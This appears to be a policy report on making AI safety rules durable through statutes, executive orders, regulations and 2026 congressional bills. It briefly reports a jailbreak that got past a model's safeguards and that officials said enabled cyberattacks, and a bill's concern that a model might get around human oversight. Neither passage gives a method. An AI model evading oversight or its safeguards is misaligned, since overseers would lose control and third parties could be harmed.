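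Another critic, Julian Eule, objected that entrenchment stops later legislators, "those with the greatest knowledge of societal needs", from acting. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, feared that a "temporary radical" majority could lock in its program, according to Doran's summary of their reply. Posner and Vermeule respond that a reckless majority can already do lasting damage by other means, such as selling off federal land cheaply. They concede more on knowledge, accepting that entrenchment limits legislators' ability to act on new information and that this drawback has to be weighed against the value of commitment case by case. The drawback is probably very large for the technical parts of an AI rule. If Congress had entrenched its 1992 law on digital recorders, a minority in either chamber could have kept it in force after it became obsolete.

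Doran finds neither side's constitutional case convincing. Critics of entrenchment argue that every Congress must have full authority over legislation, but this is circular because the dispute is over whether full authority includes the power to bind the next Congress. Posner and Vermeule are right that the Constitution does not expressly forbid entrenchment, but they cannot point to a provision that expressly permits it. Doran's own objection is practical. Each chamber controls its own procedure, and Congress decides whether it has validly passed a law, so a later majority could ignore a two-thirds requirement an earlier one imposed. Doran doubts that binding entrenchment exists in federal law.

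This seems right, so an unrepealable AI statute is not a realistic option in the United States. Congress can still make repeal harder, which Doran calls soft entrenchment. Much of this protection can be political. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point to Social Security, the US public pension system, which has no legal protection against repeal. President Franklin Roosevelt designed it to create supporters who would defend it. A market in pollution permits can also create supporters, because companies have a stake in the permits they hold. An AI testing law might similarly create a profession of auditors with an interest in keeping it. They would have the same interest in keeping an obsolete test, so this kind of protection, too, makes it harder to change a rule in response to new information.

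### Sunset clauses, reviews and updatable details

Several common designs try to combine durability with room for change. One is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment and think it suits areas that need more flexibility than usual. A sunset clause can also limit a provision that safety advocates dislike. For example, one US draft bill would override state AI laws for only three years.

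The weakness of a sunset clause is that renewal needs roughly the same votes as the original law, so either chamber of Congress can end the rule by doing nothing. James Madison warned Thomas Jefferson in 1790 that if all laws expired on a fixed date, "the most violent struggles" would follow between those who wanted to revive the old laws and those who wanted to change them. Companies would also plan around the expiry date. The developer in the earlier example would not build a $25 million laboratory for a rule with three years left, because the laboratory would save only $24 million.

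A scheduled review keeps the rule in force and requires someone to check whether it still works. The Institute for Law & AI reports that US agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, although reviews often work well in other countries and many experts still recommend them. Reviewers can easily find that a threshold is out of date and change nothing, especially if they have no power to act on what they find.

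The most promising design fixes the duty in a statute and lets an agency update the technical details. The EU AI Act does this by letting the Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a rule that the statute empowers it to issue, and the European Parliament or the member governments can block it.

So far the difficulty has been getting the Commission to use this power. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months. Bertuzzi also noted that updates could make the law less predictable, since a developer planning a long training run wants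 to know which rules will apply when it ends.

The delay matters more now that the Commission can enforce the duties. The EU postponed many of the Act's duties on high-risk systems but, according to The National Law Review, kept those on general-purpose models on schedule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff that July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If the threshold is outdated, a team of that size could spend much of its time on models that pose little risk.

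An agency can update a rule fairly quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia modified its chips to stay within the limits. A year later Commerce extended the restrictions to the modified chips. It waived the usual 30-day wait, and the new rule took effect within a week.

A hostile agency could use the same power to make a rule meaningless, for example by raising a compute threshold until no model qualifies. Lawmakers can guard against this by setting a minimum level of protection that the agency cannot go below. The EU did so when it amended the AI Act in 2026. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can now limit some duties on AI in products such as machinery, but only where other EU law gives equal or better protection and the change does not reduce the Act's overall level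 of protection.

### A test for each part of a rule

A rule-maker can decide how hard each part of a rule should be to reverse by imagining two successors. One shares the rule's aim and knows more about the technology. The other wants to get rid of the rule, or is under pressure from a company that does. The rule-maker should put the parts that only the opponent would want to change in the instrument that is hardest to reverse, and let an agency change the parts that only the better-informed supporter would want to change. The table applies this test to a law that requires frontier developers to test their models and report serious incidents.

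| Part of the rule | Would a better-informed supporter change it? | Would an opponent gain by changing it? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Probably not | Yes | Fix |
| Statement of the rule's purpose | Probably not | Yes | Fix |
| Format of the reports | Yes | Hardly | Leave open |
| Which models the law covers | Yes | Yes | Leave open within limits |
| Which tests developers must run | Yes | Yes | Leave open within limits |

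The hard cases are the parts that both successors would want to change, such as a compute threshold. The statute can set the threshold's purpose and let the agency choose the number or even replace the measure, since the supercomputer controls failed because of the measure they used. The statute can also guard against neglect, for instance by having a technical panel propose a threshold every year that takes effect unless the agency rejects it with written reasons.

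Sometimes a rule's supporters might want to drop even its central duty once they know more. A ban on training models above a certain size could become pointless if developers learn to reach the same capabilities with much smaller models. A duty to report incidents is safer to entrench, because it is useful under many views of where the danger lies and the reports help later rule-makers find out which view is right.

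## Making AI safety rules by executive order

An executive order is a poor way to impose duties that a political opponent would want to remove, but it may be the only option for a president who lacks the votes to pass a statute. What that president can achieve depends mainly on whether an existing statute gives the executive branch power over companies, and on how much agencies can build before a successor takes office.

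### From legal authority to implementation

A president needs legal authority to issue an executive order. Being head of the executive branch is usually enough for instructions to officials, such as Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws. Instructions to private companies nearly always need a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose when President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman that power, and the government returned the mills to their owners.

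The White House then drafts the order and clears it with the agencies that will carry it out. In *Between Two Fires*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower describes this as an often lengthy negotiation, which takes more time and expertise the more an order changes. Revoking an old order takes less work than rewriting it, because nobody has to agree on new text. That may be why fewer than 1 percent of the amendments that presidents made between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote an order. A new president who dislikes a few sections of a long AI order therefore has a reason to revoke all of it.

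An order can still fail on the day of signing, as Trump's main order on frontier AI did at the first attempt. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), on May 20, 2026, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that voluntary review of new models could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

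Trump's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a leaked draft with a 90-day review window, but the final order allows up to 30 days. Because only the president has to agree, an order can be adopted quickly, but a single phone call can also stop or weaken it.

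Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

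The order gave agencies 30 days for most of its cybersecurity tasks and 60 days for the framework, but no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the order's new clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Officials nevertheless finished the framework at about the deadline. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The process took about two months from the signing, and it would be hard to pass a statute or conclude a treaty that quickly.

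### What an order can require of companies

Order 14409 does not require any company to do anything. Trump cited no particular statute for it, only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States". A president who wants to compel AI companies has to look for authority in statutes on defense production, exports or government purchasing.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, most of which expires unless Congress renews it. The act originally had seven sets of powers, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the power to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress has reauthorized the act at least 53 times, but it let the powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. It then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional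 Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, but the power to collect information from industry is not one of them.

So even if Biden's reporting duty had survived the change of president, it would probably have lost its legal basis for several weeks in late 2025. The Defense Production Act still has support from both parties. One bill would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to use the act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

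Export law gives the executive branch a more forceful power, which the Commerce Department used on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed Order 14409. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter on June 12 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment.

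The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Sacks said it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce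 lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the strictest federal rule yet on a frontier model and had lasted 18 days.

Section 3(c) of Order 14409 did not bar this letter. In it, Trump said only that nothing in that section authorizes a licensing requirement for new models, which is not a ban on mandatory licensing. In section 5, he left intact the powers that agencies have under other laws. The order therefore did not promise companies that oversight would be voluntary.

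The letter may also have made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer that agreed to a similar request on the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's models has a strong reason to cooperate, even though participation is voluntary under the order.

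Purchasing power is the mildest of the three. Presidents have long used a 1949 statute on federal procurement to attach conditions to contracts, and governors can do much the same. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks such standards can quickly shape expectations in the wider market. But they bind only companies that want the government's business. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic and tried to label it a "supply chain risk", a move that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. Anthropic went to court and still released two new frontier models, so a large developer can evidently manage without the Pentagon as a customer.

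### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders formally stay in force for a long time. Thrower (2017) studied orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, updated Thrower's data to January 18, 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders, and also examined what each order did. They suspected that a successor gains little by revoking an order whose effects are already hard to reverse.

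They therefore divided the orders into two groups. One group directly released, moved or assigned government property or people, for example by selling land, deploying troops or relocating an office. The other group changed rules, set up commissions or asked for recommendations. Software that searched for certain phrases classified 63 percent of the orders. Researchers read and classified the rest without knowing the date or the president, and two researchers classifying the same order agreed 89 percent of the time. The table gives the main results, with one figure from *Between Two Fires* for comparison. All the results except that figure leave out ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for a holiday.

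| Orders | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1937–2021 | Presidents have revoked 26% |
| Moved or assigned property or people | 1937–2021 | Presidents have revoked 21% |
| Did neither | 1937–2021 | Presidents have revoked 30% |
| All | The next full presidential term | 11% chance of revocation |
| Other party wins the presidency | The next full presidential term | Chance rises by about 4.5 points |
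| President's party also controlled Congress at signing | The next full presidential term | Chance rises by about 3 points |
| All, from *Between Two Fires* | 1949–2013 | Presidents have revoked 31% |

The 9-point gap between the two groups shrinks to 6.6 points when Lowande and Poznansky look only at the next term and allow for political conditions. A change of party also seems to matter less for orders that moved property or people, but the data are too noisy to be sure. The groups may also differ in other ways. For example, a transfer of public land may survive partly because few people outside the area object to it. Lowande and Poznansky reply that orders in the first group scored higher on an independent measure of significance, but an order can be significant without being controversial, so this only partly answers the objection.

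An 11 percent chance of revocation over a four-year term means that about 3 in every 100 surviving orders are revoked each year. This rate would greatly understate the risk to an AI order that the other party has attacked.

One problem with the data is that it includes many orders that nobody was contesting. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete. That cleanup could account for as much as a fifth of all the revocations in the data. It also means that hundreds of orders had counted as durable for years after they stopped mattering, so the figures for formal durability are a poor measure of effective durability. Lowande and Poznansky focus on the next presidential term partly to exclude such cleanups from their analysis.

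Many other revocations were updates. Presidents from the signer's party made most of them, and in 29 percent of cases presidents revoked their own orders.

A contested order is most at risk in the months after the presidency changes party. *Between Two Fires* reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009 and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. An annual average therefore understates the risk when a new party takes office. Thrower finds that presidents change fewer orders when they face an opposing Congress or public disapproval. New presidents are often popular and often have a friendly Congress, so neither restraint is likely to protect an order in those months.

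The White House changed party at six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If a new president from the other party always revokes a contested order, such an order has roughly a one in three chance of surviving the next election, whereas the average order has an 89 percent chance of surviving the whole of the next term. That assumption would be too pessimistic if applied to every AI order, since Biden kept Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI. It seems about right for an order that the other party's candidate has promised to repeal.

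The data also stop two days before Biden took office, so they miss Trump's large batch of revocations in 2025. One of Lowande and Poznansky's examples of durability was Clinton's order on environmental justice, which Bush and first-term Trump had both left in force despite opposing that work. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

AI orders are mostly the kind that presidents revoke more often. Biden's 2023 order consisted largely of requests for reports, guidelines and rules, and so does Order 14409. This is now typical of executive orders. Until the early 1950s, most orders directly moved property or people, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has done so.

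### Trump's return to testing

After the framework, the administration took further steps that relied on cooperation with companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for a lunch about AI risks and then signed an order (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). An executive order cannot change the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress has put in statute.

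Technology companies signed a separate accord at the same time as the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On that description, the accord is a political commitment. A later president could revoke the order without ending the accord, and the companies could leave the accord while the order stayed in force.

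On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

Within two years of revoking Biden's order, Trump had set up a pre-release review of frontier models. The renewed interest seems to have been a response to the models' capabilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein link Bessent's large role in AI policy to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. Models would probably have gained that ability even if Biden had never signed an order.

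This is fairly good evidence that even an administration hostile to AI regulation will want to test models that could threaten national security. But the new review is much narrower than the old order. It concentrates on cyberattacks, and companies can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. Trump has not restored the duty to report large training runs.

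For more than 16 months between the two orders, the government also had no settled procedure for handling a model with dangerous abilities. In late May 2026, after the cancelled signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the White House would have to improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later. Trump had signed Order 14409 by then, but agencies had not yet designed the framework. If a procedure from 2023 had survived, it might have given officials a less drastic option than an order that took two models offline around the world.

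### Making executive action last

A president can make an order more durable by getting agencies to turn it into something a successor cannot cancel with a signature, most obviously a regulation. To undo a regulation, an agency normally needs a new round of public comment and reasons that will stand up in court.

Requiring the government to give good reasons for ending a policy can save the policy. In his first term, Trump tried to end a program that protects immigrants who arrived in the United States as children. The program rested on an agency's decision, which courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2020 because the Department of Homeland Security had not properly explained its decision or considered how much people relied on the program. Courts cannot review a president's own orders under that act, as Thrower points out, so nobody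 could have demanded similar reasons for revoking the 2023 AI order.

A regulation has to be finished early enough in a presidential term to get this protection. Otherwise Congress can cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which applies only to recent regulations and doesn't allow a Senate filibuster. If a regulation reaches Congress near the end of a session, the period for canceling it this way restarts in the next session. So a new president and a friendly Congress can cancel most regulations that agencies finished in roughly the last five months of the previous administration.

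To meet this deadline, Biden's reporting rule had to be final by about the start of August 2024, nine months after the order, but Commerce did not propose it until September. If Commerce had rushed to finalize the rule in January 2025, Congress could have cancelled it, which would also have barred Commerce from issuing a similar rule later without a new statute. Because the rule stayed a proposal, a later administration can still try again. A president who wants a lasting regulation on AI should therefore probably order it in the first year of the term.

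Even an early regulation depends on the statute that authorizes it. A rule based on the Defense Production Act would be at risk whenever the act lapsed. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a rule that stretches an old statute to cover AI is easier to defeat in court. A regulation also needs officials willing to enforce it, as the Diffusion Rule showed.

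Agreements with companies are much quicker to make. Earlier in 2026, the AI testing center CAISI reached agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release, and Order 14409 built on them. According to GovConWire, Anthropic made four commitments to the government after the dispute over Fable 5, including one on access and evaluation before release. Revoking an order does not cancel these agreements. But they are voluntary, so a developer might stop cooperating when a test could delay an important release.

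Ordinary contracts are firmer because cancelling them costs money. Lowande and Poznansky give the example of the barrier on the Mexican border. Biden paused construction in 2021, but his administration had to cancel contracts and change its position in numerous court cases, and the barrier Trump had already built stayed up. An agency could similarly sign a multi-year contract with outside laboratories to test AI models. A successor could normally still end the contract, but would have to pay for the work already done and explain why the tests were no longer necessary.

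Staff and facilities have a similar effect. An order that assigns a government computing cluster to model testing would belong to the group of orders that Lowande and Poznansky find more durable, while an order that asks for a report on testing would not. Computing clusters and expert staff are less permanent than land and buildings, though, because clusters need replacing after a few years and experts can leave for better-paid jobs in industry. Both also need money from Congress. Lowande and Poznansky find that orders signed when the other party controls at least part of Congress are 19 points less likely to move property or people, perhaps because Congress gives such presidents fewer resources. This method may therefore be hardest to use for presidents who turn to executive orders because Congress is hostile.

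Publishing results needs less support. Once an agency has released its test methods and findings, a later president can remove them from a website but cannot make them secret again. Other governments, state regulators and companies can go on using them. Current arrangements make little use of this. CAISI's early agreements did not provide for publishing results, and the NSA's benchmark under Order 14409 is classified. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. But the NSA could publish the general method, or the fact that a model had passed, without helping attackers much. If the program ended today, outside researchers would have very little to work from.

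## Passing an AI safety statute in the US Congress

Congress has been far slower than the White House, which produced its review framework for frontier models in about two months. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

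### The route of a bill

A bill goes first to a committee, and the chair decides whether the committee takes it up. Most bills get no further. The majority party can also discourage amendments it dislikes. When the House Science Committee considered a set of AI bills in 2026, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend one so that the standards agency NIST could study how data centers affect nearby communities. Rivas said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the whole bill if the amendment came up, and she did not offer it.

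In the House, the majority party's leaders then choose which bills get a vote, and a bill needs a simple majority to pass. Passing the Senate is harder because senators can keep a debate going indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

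Congressional leaders can hold back even a bill with sponsors from both parties. In September 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), published the same day, reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

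Single-party control of Congress and the White House helps a statute pass, but less than one might expect. The political scientists Ansolabehere and Palmer counted significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010. In the twentieth century, Congress passed about four more such acts per two-year term under single-party control than under divided control. But party control does not explain the long-run trends. The Democratic Congress of 1969, under Richard Nixon, passed far more significant acts than the Republican Congress of 1897, under William McKinley.

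### Why a statute is hard to repeal

Repealing a law takes the same steps as enacting one, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold also protects a law after it has passed. A minority of 41 senators can block its repeal.

Even well-organized campaigns for repeal often fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. Only the drive against the constitutional ban on alcohol succeeded, ending in 1933 a ban ratified in 1919. Democrats called for repeal of all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, without success. Republicans campaigned against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, until a final attempt at repeal failed in 2017.

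Votes from both parties did not prevent these campaigns. Prohibition began as a nonpartisan cause, and most House Democrats had voted for Taft–Hartley before their party turned against it.

Budget reconciliation is one of several ways around the 60-vote requirement. It limits Senate debate on certain tax and spending bills, so a simple majority is enough to pass them. However, senators can strike provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to their policy. Republicans used reconciliation in 2017 to try to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, and fell one Senate vote short. That December they used it again to pass a tax bill that kept the requirement to have health insurance but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero.

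A hostile majority could try the same with the fines in an AI law, leaving a duty with no penalty for breaking it. This might fail because fines on a handful of AI developers would raise little, so their effect on the budget could look incidental. The health insurance penalty, by contrast, brought in billions of dollars a year. A duty to report incidents, with no money attached, would be even harder to remove through this procedure.

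Another way to repeal a statute is to attach the repeal to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as one that funds the government, because few members will vote down the whole bill over one item. In December 2019 Congress used a spending bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive employer health plans before it took effect. Supporters of AI rules can use the same method to pass them. Congress put provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI into the defense authorization act for 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

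The filibuster is a Senate practice that a simple majority can in effect change, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. If a majority did the same for ordinary bills, a party that held the White House, the House and 51 Senate seats could pass or repeal an AI statute without any votes from the other party.

The Affordable Care Act survived as a whole but lost several of its most important parts. Scheffler (2024) calls these parts the law's "ghosts" and notes that some disappeared before they took effect and others with very little public attention. Scheffler attributes this partly to a trade-off between passing a law and entrenching it. Sponsors of an AI bill face this trade-off when they try to win votes by delaying its duties or making them depend on later funding.

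### How long statutes, programs and agencies last

Congress seldom repeals major laws outright. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Birkhead and Ragusa, 2015) counts 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. These figures do not show what share of major laws were repealed, because they do not include how many were in force.

The repeals came in bursts. LegBranch's research summary, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), explains that repeal is most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. Republicans were in that position when they took both chambers in 1995. The model predicts that being one standard deviation more united would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade,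 more unity made no difference.

Control of Congress now changes hands more often. In the ten years before January 1995, Republicans were in the minority for nine of the ten House and Senate terms (five in each chamber). Democrats will have been in the minority for six of the previous ten when they take over in January 2027. A burst of repeals on the scale of the 1990s therefore seems less likely, although united parties make one more likely. Tax laws and wartime laws have been the most likely to be repealed, and an AI safety statute would normally be neither.

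An AI safety statute also risks being amended. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amends significant laws and found that those made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. In a later project report, they again found that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government. These findings suggest that a bipartisan AI law might not last unchanged. However, Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, and an AI law with technical details will need amendments, so early change is not always a loss for the law's supporters.

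Programs that depend on a statute can also end when party control of Congress changes. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected both how long programs lasted and how much money they received.

The best evidence on whether a statute protects an office comes from studies of federal agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) tracked 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 (59 percent) had ended by the end of 1997. The table shows how several conditions changed the chance that a surviving agency would end in a given year.

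| Condition | Effect on an agency's chance of ending |
| --- | --- |
| Congress created the agency by statute, not the executive by its own action | About half as high |
| The president is from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party controls Congress and the presidency | About twice as high |
| Full control has passed from one party to the other | 236% higher |

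Lewis's data cover about 6,500 years of agency life, so about 4 percent of agencies ended each year overall. If the two types of agency each account for about half of those years, the annual rate was roughly 2.6 percent for agencies created by statute and 5.2 percent for the others. At those rates, 77 percent of agencies created by statute would last ten years, compared with 59 percent of the others.

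Lewis's result contradicts an earlier study by Herbert Kaufman, who found no difference between the two types. Kaufman's sample left out agencies that were created after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it was biased toward durable ones. Lewis's estimate is more reliable, though it may overstate how much a statute protects an agency. Congress tends to write an agency into law when the agency already has broad support, and that support would give it some protection even without a statute.

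An agency's work can also continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. An agency can also survive but lose much of its mission, as the AI Safety Institute did in 2025 when it was renamed CAISI. Lewis would not have counted that as an ending, because the office stayed where it was.

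*How long do policy changes matter* compares state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, against just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the losing proposals later passed, within a few years or decades. These figures suggest that winning a close vote can matter for a very long time, but they may not carry over to Congress because they cover state policies that voters approved directly.

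### What the 2026 bills offered for votes

The first serious attempt at a broad federal law on frontier AI was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Each would also have to explain how it protects model weights, responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human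 oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt California's law requiring developers to summarize their training data. The document described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the standards. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

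This bargain pleased few people. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, argued that the draft would turn the existing floor of state protections into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

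On July 23, the six members introduced the parts on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The bill would set national standards on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Requirements would increase with the developer's size. Franklin, a Republican sponsor, stressed that the bill targeted only a handful of companies, which probably made it easier for members worried about small firms to support it.

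A much smaller bill, also from Obernolte, would codify CAISI. The House Science Committee backed it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, while Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The chair, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the funding question to hinder the bill.

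The committee thus agreed partly by postponing the hardest question. Authorizing money does not provide it, so Congress could appropriate less than $20 million in any year.

By early December, sponsors had dropped the bargain over state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare three new proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined this version, although the two are still talking.
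- The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Celeste Maloy is its only Republican backer, and the bill is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

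Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that evaluators would need no license and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

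The table sets out what sponsors gave up and what support they had.

| Proposal | Concession or limit | State laws | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act draft | Preemption in exchange for federal duties | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Three members from each party |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Narrower scope than the draft; lighter duties for smaller developers | Uniform national standards | The same six members |
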